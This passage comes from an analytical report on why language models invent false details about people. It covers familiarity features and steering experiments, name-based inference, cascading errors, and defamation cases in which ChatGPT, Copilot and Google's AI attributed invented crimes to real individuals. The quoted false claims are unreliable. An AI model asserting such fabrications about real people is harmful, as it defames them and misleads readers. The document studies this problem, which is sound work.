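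Marta Lind's name could switch off the default if the training text covers another Marta Lind, perhaps a footballer. The three pasted fragments might also switch it off, but Anthropic's examples don't show whether fragments can do this, because the questions in them supplied only a name.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 some months before Anthropic's work (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands, each of which is a candidate feature.

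They first asked the models for attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded everything in between, which means that the half-familiar cases, where Anthropic found its natural fabrication, played no part in the search. They then scored each feature $j$ by

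$$s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

where $f_j$ is the share of entities on which the feature is active. A score of 1 would mean that the feature is active on every unknown entity and no known one. The known-entity score reverses the subtraction. For each, they chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest, so that it had to work for all four. In Gemma, the resulting unknown-entity feature responds to the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and to the non-existent film *20 Angry Men*.

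To test whether the features mattered, Ferrando and colleagues steered the model. They added a multiple of a feature's direction $d$ to the internal state $x$:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

$\alpha$ was about twice the typical length of $x$, so the addition was larger than the state it modified. On 100 questions about unknown entities, boosting the unknown-entity feature in the smaller Gemma model raised abstention to almost 100% for all four entity types. Editing the weights so that the model could no longer write in that direction greatly reduced abstention. Boosting the known-entity feature made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it otherwise declined to answer questions about.

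The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but their features also changed the chat model's behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues concluded that later training had repurposed a signal created during pretraining. They also found a way this signal might affect answers. Certain attention heads, the components that move information between words, carry facts about a name to the place where the answer begins. These heads attended less to unknown names, and boosting the unknown-entity feature made them attend less to known names too.

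But a model can detect that a name is unknown without acting on it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that a simple linear test on a model's internal state separated fake entities from real ones perfectly from the fifth layer on. Pushing the state along the direction used for detection hardly made the model abstain and could even worsen fabrication, because a mechanism that copied the name into the output had a stronger effect. Another direction controlled refusal but was a poor detector. Rotating the detection direction 15° towards it raised refusals from 13% to 60% on one difficult test. This gap between detection and control appeared in four models and was present before instruction training. A base model may therefore represent a name as fake and still complete the sentence.

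### Steering compared with natural activity

A strong intervention can change a model's behaviour through pathways that its ordinary activity never uses. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) audited Ferrando and colleagues' features with this problem in mind.

Much of the original result held up in the smaller Gemma model. On 800 held-out entities, the known-entity feature distinguished known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.87, and the unknown-entity feature did so with 0.75. (AUROC is the chance of ranking a random pair of one known and one unknown entity in the right order, so 0.5 is guessing.) Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities. The original scoring method, which matched stock phrases, would have given 92% instead of 79%, so part of the near-universal abstention that Ferrando and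 colleagues reported may come from how they scored the answers.

Che and Li then set the feature to fixed values at the name itself. In unedited prompts, its score had a 95th percentile of about 16 and never exceeded 32, while the published steering took it to about 118. Setting it near the 95th percentile raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it to 118 raised abstention by 12 points. The published steering also alters the prompt after the name, which probably explains much of the remaining gap to 46 points.

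A more direct test exchanges values between matched questions. Let $A_K$ be the share of questions about known entities on which the unedited model abstains, and $A_U$ the share for similar questions about unknown ones. The natural difference in abstention is

$$D = A_U - A_K$$

Installation copies the feature's natural value from the question about the unknown entity into the one about the known entity, and removal does the reverse. If $A_{K \leftarrow U}$ and $A_{U \leftarrow K}$ are the shares of abstentions after these two edits, the fractions of the natural difference that they account for are

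$$\text{installation} = \frac{A_{K \leftarrow U} - A_K}{D} \qquad \text{removal} = \frac{A_U - A_{U \leftarrow K}}{D}$$

If the unknown-entity feature fully accounted for abstention, both fractions would be 1. On 148 matched pairs, Gemma abstained on 41 more unknown entities than known ones. Installing the feature's natural values produced a net five extra abstentions, so the fraction is 5/41, or 0.12.

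Che and Li ran the same tests on a simpler representation of familiarity, the difference between a model's average internal state on known names and on unknown names, which the table calls the "known–unknown direction". They also added a rescue test, in which they disturbed the model at an earlier layer, restored only the feature or direction at a later one, and measured how much of the lost behaviour returned. The bottom row is a comparison from grammar, a set of 147 features that help a tiny model choose between "is" and "are".

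| Representation | Model | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Known–unknown direction | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Verb-agreement features | Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The four effects of the two published features are each too small to distinguish from zero with 148 pairs. The tests can detect a strong effect, as they did for the grammar features.

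The known-entity feature also failed a test that compared common and rare names for the same entity. Models were 11.2 points more accurate when a question used the common name than when it used a rare one, such as "BFP4F" for the game *Battlefield Play4Free*. Copying the whole internal state at the name from the common-name prompt to the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none.

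The broader directions did better, but Llama and Gemma showed opposite patterns. In Llama, installing the "unknown" value was nearly enough to produce abstention, but removing it hardly reduced abstention, possibly because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, removing the value had a large effect and installing it had a modest one, so the signal may be necessary in many cases but not sufficient on its own.

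The models contain a familiarity signal, and in Llama that signal can come close to producing abstention at its natural strength. The audit undermines the narrower claim that a single published feature controls whether a model abstains. A developer can make the model abstain by boosting that feature, but can't tell from its normal value whether the model is about to invent something. In both of Che and Li's samples of unknown entities, the unedited Gemma model failed to abstain on nearly two-thirds of the questions.

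Anthropic's circuit is harder to assess because Che and Li didn't test Claude. Anthropic's interventions also needed unusually strong changes, so the same doubt applies. The circuit is best read as a plausible partial account of one 2024 model. The models Che and Li did test are small and also date from 2024, and the only people the tests covered were basketball players.

### When an error looks like knowledge

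Even a perfect familiarity signal would show only that a model has stored something about a name. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a model uses what it has stored and still gets the answer wrong.

The paper's example is a former US president whom training text often mentions together with Chicago. A model that completes "was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is wrong, but it has drawn on a real association. The association can mislead people as well. The paper's example of a correct completion is that he studied in Chicago, but he taught law there and earned his degrees elsewhere.

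Cheang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 12,293 fill-in-the-blank questions, and it got 8,787 wrong. To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the name to the answer and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They classed an error as "associated", meaning that it depended on something stored about the name, if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as "unassociated" otherwise. By this measure, 1,406 errors (16%) were associated. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, so the share could be higher or lower.

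Associated errors looked much like correct answers throughout the model. In both, the internal representation of the name was about equally strong, the later layers relied on it about as heavily, and the model concentrated its probability on a few answers. In unassociated errors, the name contributed less and the model spread its probability over many candidates. That would fit the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai.

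Detectors trained on Llama's internal states could therefore distinguish unassociated errors from correct answers well, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93, but for associated errors the AUROCs were only 0.58 to 0.69. Using the probability of the answer to detect associated errors gave 0.49, no better than guessing. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, and only indirectly whether the answer is true.

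This limits refusal tuning, which trains a model to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. The table shows how often Llama refused after two versions of this tuning. In both, the training data also included correct answers that the model was supposed to keep giving.

| Kind of error it learned to refuse | Refused unassociated errors | Refused associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82% | 28% |
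| Associated | 23.5% | 33% |

The model trained on unassociated errors refused 28% of the questions that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. Its refusals therefore didn't distinguish correct answers from errors on questions where it had something to recall. Training directly on associated errors barely helped, apparently because they share no internal pattern for the model to learn.

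How much this matters depends on how well known the person is. Cheang and colleagues divided their subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views. In the least viewed group, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors, compared with 34% and 14% in the most viewed group. If the pattern extends to people without a Wikipedia page, most of what a model invents about Lind from her name alone would be unassociated errors, which detectors catch and refusal tuning reduces. Someone like Monperrus, about whom models have learned some facts, would be more exposed to associated errors, which pass as knowledge. A check that let answers through whenever a name seemed familiar would miss many of them.

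Those questions each asked for one fact about a name given without context. A user who pastes in Lind's staff list, post and newsletter gives the model real information to use. Cheang and colleagues didn't test prompts like this, so it is uncertain whether a detector would classify a false claim about depression as a guess about a stranger or as recalled information.

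## How gaps are filled with the details of a typical life

When a model answers without facts about a person, its word choices follow patterns in text about similar people. If a user asks for a short biography of Marta Lind and mentions only that she teaches in Sweden, the model is more likely to give her a teaching degree than a law degree, and a childhood in Gothenburg than one in Lima.

If $c$ is the information in the prompt and $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are the details of the biography, the probability that the model writes that biography is

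$$P(d_1, \dots, d_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(d_i \mid c, d_1, \dots, d_{i-1})$$

Each detail depends on the prompt and on the details before it. Suppose the model writes five details about Lind, and each has a 60% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are true is $0.6^5$, or about 8%, so the biography is likely to contain an error even if every detail is a sensible guess.

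### What a name adds

A name changes these guesses because most names are commoner in some groups than in others. For an attribute $a$, Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

$$\frac{P(a \mid \text{name})}{P(\text{not } a \mid \text{name})} = \frac{P(\text{name} \mid a)}{P(\text{name} \mid \text{not } a)} \times \frac{P(a)}{P(\text{not } a)}$$

Suppose the prompt places Lind in Finland instead, 5% of people there are native Swedish speakers, and the surname is 40 times as common among them as among everyone else. The surname then raises the probability that she is a native Swedish speaker from 5% to 68%, because it multiplies the odds by 40, from 5:95 to 200:95. Training a language model on text in which names and languages occur together has a similar effect, though the model doesn't work through this calculation.

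Names reveal some attributes much better than others. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) gave GPT models only the username and display name of 263 accounts on X. The models identified gender correctly for 94% of accounts but the exact age group for only 35%, though they came within one group for 77%. Names gave them only partial cues to race. *NameBERT* (2026), a paper on predicting nationality from names, describes similar earlier findings that language models did very well on gender and about as well as other methods on ethnicity.

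Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the test in the opposite direction, giving six models a sentence with a blank and two first names to choose from. Over 300,000 responses, the models preferred names that were less stereotypically male, older, more popular and white, but the preference depended heavily on the sentence. If a sentence about a job makes one name more likely than another, that name should also make the job more likely, but only if the model's probabilities are consistent in both directions. The result is therefore indirect evidence about what a model would write about Lind.

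Some guesses look more like defaults than conclusions drawn from the evidence. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B guessed the country of chatbot users from conversations from which their explicit statements about themselves had been removed. Its F1 score was 0.86, compared with 0.26 for a rule that always picks the most common country. But in one set of 124 predictions, 113 named the United States or the United Kingdom. According to the study, the model's guesses came from both clues left in the text and assumptions based on stereotypes.

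### What published biographies add

A model asked for a biography also imitates existing biographies, and the people they describe are an unusual group. In an early test for the magazine Prospect, a writer repeatedly asked ChatGPT for their own biography. ChatGPT usually added a false master's degree from Harvard, and sometimes a false doctorate from MIT. The writer had taught at both universities but had only a bachelor's degree. When friends tried the same thing, ChatGPT credited them with MacArthur grants they had never received. It also gave several computer scientists Nobel prizes, although there is no Nobel prize in computer science.

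In the biographies, nearly everyone in the group also had a spouse and two children, including people who were actually single. Some of the biographies ended with the subject's death. The writer says this happens because people with degrees and prizes are the ones who get biographies, people mention their families when they are happy about them, and many biographies are obituaries.

This was an informal test among friends, and ChatGPT has changed a great deal since then. The explanation still fits later errors, such as the research grants that three models falsely attributed to Martin Monperrus. It also means that a "typical" life in a model's output is typical of published lives. For example, a teacher with a biography online may well have won an award, though most teachers haven't.

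### Fifty attributes and a broken last word

In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) systematically tested what models produce from a name alone. They chose 50 attributes from the database Wikidata, including eye colour, occupation, date of birth and convictions, and wrote up to five sentences for each. Commercial chatbots don't report the probability they assign to an arbitrary sentence, so Staufer and Morehouse gave the model a sentence with a broken last word and asked it to output the corrected word.

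If Marta Lind had blue eyes, one probe would read "Marta Lind's eye color is bl". Others would end in random pairs of letters, 20 for each attribute. With five sentences and one true value, this makes 5 × (1 + 20) = 105 probes, five of which contain the first two letters of the true answer. Staufer and Morehouse also ran each probe with the word "Person" in place of the name and subtracted the resulting probability, in order to remove what the model would write about anybody. They then ranked each value $v$ by

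$$\text{score}(v) = 0.95 \, \frac{c(v)}{\max_u c(u)} + 0.05 \, p(v)$$

Here $c(v)$ is the number of probes that produced the value $v$, and $p(v)$ is its average probability after the subtraction. A separate confidence score measures how much the answers agree.

They first compared public figures who have extensive Wikipedia coverage with 100 invented names, using three small open models and five commercial ones. Each invented name combined a first name and a surname from different countries, and was used only if a Google search suggested no similar real name. The models were more confident about the famous people, and the difference was clear in most models. GPT-4o gave the famous people's dates of birth with a precision of 0.83. The chance of guessing a full date is below 1 in 35,000, so the model must have stored many of those dates.

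For the invented names, most models gave default answers. One of the eight, Ministral 8B, instead spread its answers almost evenly and had a confidence near zero. Some defaults were poor guesses even for a random person. For example, many models answered "ambidextrous" for handedness, although most people are right-handed. Confidence could also be high when almost every answer was wrong. GPT-4o's average confidence about the net worth of famous people was 0.85, but its precision was 0.01.

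Next, 303 residents of 19 EU countries each entered their own name, chose three attributes and judged GPT-4o's answers. They marked 45% of its top guesses as correct. GPT-4o reached 60% accuracy on eleven attributes, but some of those results come from very few people. The table shows six of the eleven, followed by five that fell below 60%.

| Attribute | People who chose it | Correct | Already online, according to the participants |
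|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
| Number of people killed | 8 | 88% | 0% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% | 44% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 66% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Awards received | 3 | 67% | 67% |
| Academic degree | 23 | 17% | 87% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Handedness | 17 | 6% | 0% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 49% |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0% | 33% |

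### Stored data or a good guess?

A correct answer may not depend on any information about the person, as the second row of the table shows. The right number of people killed is almost certainly zero for all eight participants, so a program that printed "0" for everybody would do at least as well as GPT-4o. On gender, GPT-4o did better than a constant guess. About 62% of the participants were men, so always guessing "male" would have been right about that often, while GPT-4o was right 94% of the time. First names could easily account for the difference.

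Staufer and Morehouse argue that simple guessing can't explain all of the results, because accuracy stayed fairly high for less common traits such as blue eyes. A model that guessed "brown" for everyone would be wrong about blue-eyed people. But the probes could also explain the accuracy, because they gave clues to the answer. The random letter pairs always contained a vowel, so "bl", "br" and "gr" could appear only when they began the true answer. A blue-eyed participant's probes included a clue to blue five times and never one to brown.

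Subtracting the result for "Person" should cancel this advantage, because "Person's eye color is bl" also leads to "blue". But the subtraction affects only the probability term, which has a weight of 5% in the ranking. Whether five hints are enough to put "blue" first depends on how widely the other 100 answers scatter. A better control would keep the hints and change the name. If "blue" still came first, the name would have contributed nothing.

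GPT-4o was right about 61% of the attributes that participants had seen or put online, against 32% of the rest. This also seems to favour stored data, but people often post attributes that are easy to guess, such as gender and languages. Occupation is a better test because it is often online and hard to guess. It was online for 25 of the 30 people who chose it, and GPT-4o got two right. The method probably understates GPT-4o's accuracy on occupation, since it often cut answers of several words down to one.

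Names provide further evidence. GPT-4o was slightly less accurate for people with rare names (46%) than for people with common names (50%). If it were recalling records, it should have done better on rare names, because it would be less likely to confuse those people's records with someone else's. Accuracy depended more on whether participants thought their name revealed their national or cultural background. It was 50% for those who thought so and 28% for those who didn't.

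For most of the 303 people, then, base rates and cues in the name explain the correct guesses better than stored records do. A few participants may have had enough information online for GPT-4o to recall something about them, which would fit the wide spread in its confidence. In a follow-up, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) list four possible origins of a correct answer: a memorized record, an inference from cues, a combination of indirect identifiers in the training data, and a population average. They conclude that the output alone isn't enough to tell which one produced the answer.

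For the same reason, a few correct details are weak evidence that the rest of an answer is correct. A recruiter who sees that a chatbot got Lind's gender and native language right may start to trust its claims about her health, even though the chatbot could have inferred only her gender and language from her name.

### A memoir from a template

Unlike one-word answers, the memoir that Renze audited shows what a model does when it has to tell a story. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI models drafted its 366 entries, each with an anecdote from her life. The models' documented inputs were a template, two sample entries that contained personal facts, and a quotation for each day. They did not include her memoirs or other writing.

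The audit found no corroboration for 354 scenes (96.7%), including 19 that her records contradicted. Of the other 335, 108 had no connection to the record, and 227 showed what Renze calls grounded drift, in which a scene is invented around real people, employers or places from someone's life. In three ratings of samples from the book, the share of grounded drift ranged from 43% to 82%.

The prompt asked for an anecdote every day but gave the models almost no material for one, so they could only invent or refuse. The 96.7% therefore doesn't measure how often models answer factual questions about Renze incorrectly.

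The audit's stronger evidence comes from falsehoods that recurred. Several entries gave Renze children she doesn't have, a false history of ocean sailing, a car crash in adulthood that never happened, or an inflated role at her former employer Evernote. A keyword search matched each theme on four or five days. These counts are upper limits because the search also matched days that only mentioned the theme. The sailing and the crash resemble real events, since she once lived on a sailboat and survived a serious car accident as a teenager. Children are a standard part of a life story, as they were in the Prospect test, so a model could invent them without a similar starting point.

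Renze then had two models from 2026 use the same inputs to write new entries for 60 of the days. One of those models also wrote a third set, this time with excerpts from her records and instructions to use only corroborated material and to say when it lacked the information. The raters, also language models, weren't told which model had written which entry.

| Entries for the same 60 days | Corroborated | Real setting, invented scene | No anchor in the record |
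|---|---|---|---|
| Originals from 2025 | 1 | 16 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4, no records | 0 | 1 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no records | 0 | 14 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4, with excerpts | 10 | 26 | 24 |

All 120 entries that the newer models wrote without records failed the check. When the models were given excerpts from the records, the failure rate fell to 83.3%, a drop too large to be due to chance. But the number of invented scenes in real settings rose from 1 to 26. The same rater judged both sets, so the increase didn't come from a change of rater, though raters are least reliable on this category. If the increase is real, supplying records made some entries true but also made more of the false ones convincing, because a reader who checked the employer or the town in one of those 26 entries would find it correct.

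The raters saw only excerpts a search retrieved for each entry, so they may have missed support elsewhere in her records. The true failure rate with excerpts could therefore be somewhat lower than 83.3%.

### How one invented detail attracts others

A model builds on its earlier sentences without marking which were guesses. Suppose a biography of Lind begins with the unsupported claim that she grew up in Gothenburg. The University of Gothenburg then becomes the most likely place for her degree, and a school in the city the most likely first job. By the third sentence the details agree with one another, and a reader could easily mistake that agreement for corroboration, even though it all comes from the first guess.

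Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this effect in long factual answers. If $U_j$ means that claim $j$ is unsupported and $S_j$ that it is supported, the relative risk is

$$RR = \frac{P(U_{j+1} \mid U_j)}{P(U_{j+1} \mid S_j)}$$

In the Qwen3 family of open models, the relative risk rose from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters. After a supported claim, the next claim was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% of the time in the larger one. The relative risks imply rates of about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim. The larger model made fewer errors, but they clustered more. Some clustering would occur anyway, because a model may know someone's career well and their childhood badly. Chakrabarti counted only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, which reduces this problem but doesn't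 remove it.

Errors also became more frequent towards the end of an answer. On biographies from the FActScore test, the error rate of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from about 14% at the start to around 45% by the end, so the last paragraph of a long biography deserves more suspicion than the first. Because the smallest model started at 97%, its rate had little room to rise. This weakens the paper's headline claim that bigger models are less reliable, since over whole biographies 65% of the large model's claims were supported, compared with 9% of the smallest model's.

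Chakrabarti also tracked the models' uncertainty, measured as the spread of probability over possible next tokens. It jumped at the first unsupported claim and halved within one token. For example, when a model gives Lind a home town, "Gothen" is hard to predict, but "burg" follows easily from it.

*From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) examined 111 wrong answers from three models and traced the first error in such chains to missing knowledge. When asked for the fact separately, the models got it right in only 2 cases. This counts against the common explanation that the model has the right answer but must stay consistent with its first mistake. Replacing the first wrong fact with the correct one and letting the model continue reduced the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%, but a different wrong fact worked about as well, so the benefit didn't depend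 on the new fact being true. For Lind, correcting the home town would disturb the story about Gothenburg, but the model would have no true story to replace it with.

Searching the web doesn't necessarily stop one error from leading to another. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traced errors through the work of research agents, systems that plan and run many searches before they write a report. In Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that later errors depended on occurred in the first third of the process. Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, because an early error has more later steps to affect. But an agent can also act on its mistake. If it has already placed Lind in Gothenburg, it may search for a Marta Lind there and find someone by that name.

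## How true facts are joined into false events

Suppose the agent finds a Marta Lind in Gothenburg who has a shop, a husband and a drink-driving conviction, but she is not the teacher the user asked about, and none of these facts are true of the teacher. An answer that attributes them to the teacher is false even though it contains no invented details. An answer can also give a person the wrong role in a real event, or infer a relationship from two names appearing together, for example that two people are a couple or that a person is a foundation's treasurer. Magnussen and Böhme classify these as errors of identity, role and relation.

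Most of the evidence comes from people who found a false answer about themselves and complained in public. Their cases help explain how such errors arise, but they are a poor guide to how often the errors occur.

### The wrong part in a real event

In a role change, the model correctly links a person to a real event but misstates what the person did.

Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had years earlier alerted the authorities and journalists to foreign bribery by agents of the banknote company Securency, according to LSJ's *World’s first ChatGPT defamation lawsuit may come out of Australia*. ChatGPT reversed his role, falsely stating that he had pleaded guilty to bribery and been sentenced to prison, according to Sands (2023) in *Can a ‘bot’ be held accountable for defamatory statements?*. Hood heard about the false claim from constituents, Fortune (2023) reported.

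ChatGPT didn't search the web at that time, so the story came from parametric memory. It resembles the "associated" errors that Cheang and colleagues studied, where a model draws on a real link but still answers wrongly. The model had probably stored a connection between Hood's name and the scandal without storing whether he was a suspect or a whistleblower. It would then have to guess, and "suspect" is the likelier guess because coverage of a bribery scandal usually names more suspects than whistleblowers. If the ratio is nine to one, guessing "suspect" every time would be right for 90% of the names but wrong for every whistleblower. After that guess, the model could easily add a guilty plea and a prison sentence.

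Martin Bernklau spent years as a court reporter in Germany. According to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), he typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot in 2024, and it falsely described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widowers. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* traces these descriptions to defendants whose trials Bernklau had covered. One answer also included a false account of him confessing in court and showing remorse.

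The Nieman Lab article, by the computing lecturer Simon Thorne, suggests that Bernklau's reports were in the training data and linked his name with the vocabulary of the crimes. This is a plausible inference, but the companies don't disclose what the training data contains. German newspapers also often withhold defendants' full names, so the byline may be the only full name in an article about a trial.

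Retrieval could produce the same error. A trial report found by a search has the same byline above an account of the same crimes, and the model still has to work out who did what. Copilot can search the web, so the error in Bernklau's case could have arisen either way. Heise online points out that lawyers and judges are at risk of the same confusion because their names also appear mostly beside other people's offences.

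### A relation between names that occur together

In these cases, a model turns two names that appear close together or look alike into a relationship between two people. In *If You Ask AI Who You're Married To*, Al-Sibai asked several chatbots the question in the title. ChatGPT repeatedly named a non-existent "Levon Honkers" as the writer Rax King's husband, and on the third attempt it added a false report of his 44th birthday. King is married to someone else, and "Levon Honkers" is a private joke she had put in the middle of her display name on X.

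Gemini named a Syrian painter as the husband of Al-Sibai, who is unmarried. The painter had a surname similar to Al-Sibai's, was born in 1935 and apparently died in the 1980s. A chatbot also falsely reported that two of Al-Sibai's colleagues were married to each other.

These guesses rely on real patterns but apply them in the wrong direction. Many married couples share a surname, but few people who share a surname are married to each other. If 5,000 other people have someone's surname, at most one of them is that person's spouse, so a random pick has at most a 1-in-5,000 chance of being right. The question "Who is X married to?" makes a wrong guess more likely because it presupposes a spouse and asks for a name. It doesn't force an error, though, since Claude generally declined to answer.

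The display name must have come from a page on X or a copy of one, but the model could have gotten it from its training data or a search. Having the correct information available didn't guarantee a correct answer either. When King asked Gemini about her own marriage, it answered that she was single, although she often mentions her husband online.

ChatGPT probably never retrieved the legal complaint it appeared to summarize in the case of Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights. In May 2023 a journalist asked it to read and summarize the complaint, which was hosted on the web, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that defended OpenAI. The complaint was real and came from a dispute between a gun-rights foundation and the attorney general of Washington state. ChatGPT's summary described Walters as the foundation's treasurer and said the complaint accused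 him of embezzling its money. He had never held that post and the complaint contained no such accusation, according to 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese overview of such cases.

The document can't have supplied the false claim that Walters was a treasurer or the false accusation of embezzlement, so the model must have. Thorne suggests that Walters and the foundation were linked in its training data because they campaign for the same cause. Once the model had described him as a treasurer, embezzlement was the obvious accusation. A link in the prompt doesn't prove that the answer came from the linked page.

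### Two people under one name

A name is a poor identifier, but it is often the only one two documents share. A search engine finds pages that match "Marta Lind", a program places them in the model's input, and the model writes about a single "she", even if the pages describe different women. The reader then can't tell which page each statement about her came from.

The risk depends on how many people share the name. Let $p_i$ be the share of all pages with that name that concern person $i$. If three pages turn up independently, the probability that they all concern the same person is

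$$P(\text{same person}) = \sum_i p_i^3$$

If four people named Marta Lind are equally well documented, the probability that all three sources describe the same one is $4 \times (1/4)^3$, or about 6%. If one of them accounts for 70% of the pages and the other three for 10% each, it rises to 35%. Both figures assume that search results are independent, which real ones aren't. A shared town or employer would raise the probability a good deal, but the staff list, post and newsletter share neither. A model that writes one biography from all three treats the probability as 1.

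Binns and Edwards mention an American libel suit of this type. The false output attributed a convicted terrorist's acts to Jeffrey Battle, a technology expert with the same name who is known as the "Aerospace Professor".

In a German case from 2026, a doctor had been a professor and chief physician at a university hospital until June. In August, a colleague pointed out the result of a Google search for the doctor's name and the German word for a release from duties. AI Mode, the part of Google Search that writes its own answers, falsely attributed to him such a release, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits. All three concerned another former professor, according to the lawyer Pfitzer (2026) in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*.

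Pfitzer describes a mix-up between two professors and doesn't mention a shared name. Similar careers, combined with the search itself, may have been enough to cause it. The user had typed one man's name and a word from the other's story, so the pages that matched best would have included both men.

### A correct family and an invented murder

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his children, had tried to murder his third son and was serving 21 years in prison. The number of children, their gender and his home town were correct, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025).

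This case differs from the others because the murder has no known basis in a real crime. Hood's bribery scandal and the trials Bernklau covered were real, but noyb describes the murder as made up and identifies no event or namesake behind it. The model built a false event around a real family in a real town, which is an extreme example of grounded drift.

The model may have recalled the family details from a page in its training data, or it may have guessed them. If one father in five has three children, a guess of three sons would be right about 2.5% of the time (1/5 × 1/8), and less often with the town included. For one person picked in advance, a correct match would therefore be strong evidence of recall. But a great many people have asked chatbots about themselves, and someone whose false murder story includes the right family is far more likely to complain than someone whose story gets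 everything wrong, so a match in a reported case is weaker evidence.

The murder itself could come from what newspapers print about private people. They seldom give an unknown man's home town and number of children unless he has died or something terrible has happened. The 21-year prison sentence fits this explanation, since 21 years was long the maximum ordinary term in Norway and a typical Norwegian murder story would include it.

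A neighbour who recognized the three sons might believe the rest, which Holmen told noyb is what scares him most.

### What searching the web changes

Holmen's case is also the best argument for retrieval. OpenAI later made ChatGPT search the web when users ask who someone is, and noyb reports that ChatGPT then stopped repeating the false murder story. Something similar happened with Copilot after the broadcaster SWR covered Bernklau's complaint. When a reporter for The Decoder asked who he was, Copilot used SWR's report to answer that an AI system had falsely labelled him a criminal. It also cited several irrelevant videos, including one about the Nuremberg trials, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database.

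Bernklau had made the news by then, so a search could find a page that corrected the error. A published correction probably doesn't explain the change for Holmen, because ChatGPT had already stopped repeating the false story when noyb announced his complaint. Searching may have helped him because no page ChatGPT found mentioned such a crime. Lind could benefit in the same way, even though no page corrects false claims about her.

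The doctor's case is one counterexample. A better documented one appears in a ruling about two publishing companies by a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026). When a user typed one company's name into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview, a summary above the search results, began with "yes" and falsely attributed other firms' subscription traps and changing names to the publishers.

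The court compared the overview with the pages it linked to and found that none of them connected the publishers with those firms. The first source listed, a law firm's warning, didn't mention the publishers. The model therefore created the false connection when it combined the pages, although each page may have been accurate about its own subject.

Software that ties every claim to a document could have caught this, because no document supported the connection. It might miss the doctor's false conviction, since a document about the other professor would support every word except the name, and would support the name too if the two shared it. The precision score for atomic claims can also miss mix-ups between people. If the reference $C$ is the whole set of retrieved pages, a biography that takes one true claim from each of three Marta Linds scores $3/3$, although the three claims don't describe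 any one person.

A source can also be wrong. Thorne wrote in Nieman Lab that Walters "successfully sued" OpenAI, but Walters lost. A chatbot that summarized the article faithfully would repeat the mistake.

Court cases can't show how often chatbots merge two people, because nobody counts the searches in which a chatbot kept them apart. Measuring that rate would require pairs of people with the same name and separate, known records. A tester would ask about one of them and count the claims that only the other's record supports. The tester would have to repeat each question, because Google's AI generates a new answer for every query and the answers aren't reliably repeatable, as the Berlin court LG Berlin II (2026) noted. A single harmless answer about Lind is therefore weak evidence of what a recruiter will see the next day.

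Retrieval reduces the need to guess and probably prevents many errors about people with a clear public record. But when the subject is a private individual, the model can attribute someone else's real conviction to them, with a link, instead of inventing one.

### Blocking a name

A company can stop its chatbot from making a false claim even when it can't correct the claim. In a dispute that noyb brought to a regulator in April 2024, OpenAI argued that it couldn't correct a public figure's wrong date of birth and could only block it on certain prompts. According to 報新聞, newer versions of ChatGPT gave a revised description of Hood, while an older one displayed an error message when users asked about him. Microsoft gave Copilot a fixed reply to questions about Bernklau, stating that the accusations were false.

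If a version of the model blocks the name "Brian Hood", someone who types only that name won't read the false claim that he went to prison. But the block doesn't change the model's weights, and a question about "the mayor who was involved in the Securency case" doesn't contain his name. Binns and Edwards think name filters will probably fail sometimes. According to the AI Incident Database, Microsoft's early attempts to remove the false claims about Bernklau worked only for a while.

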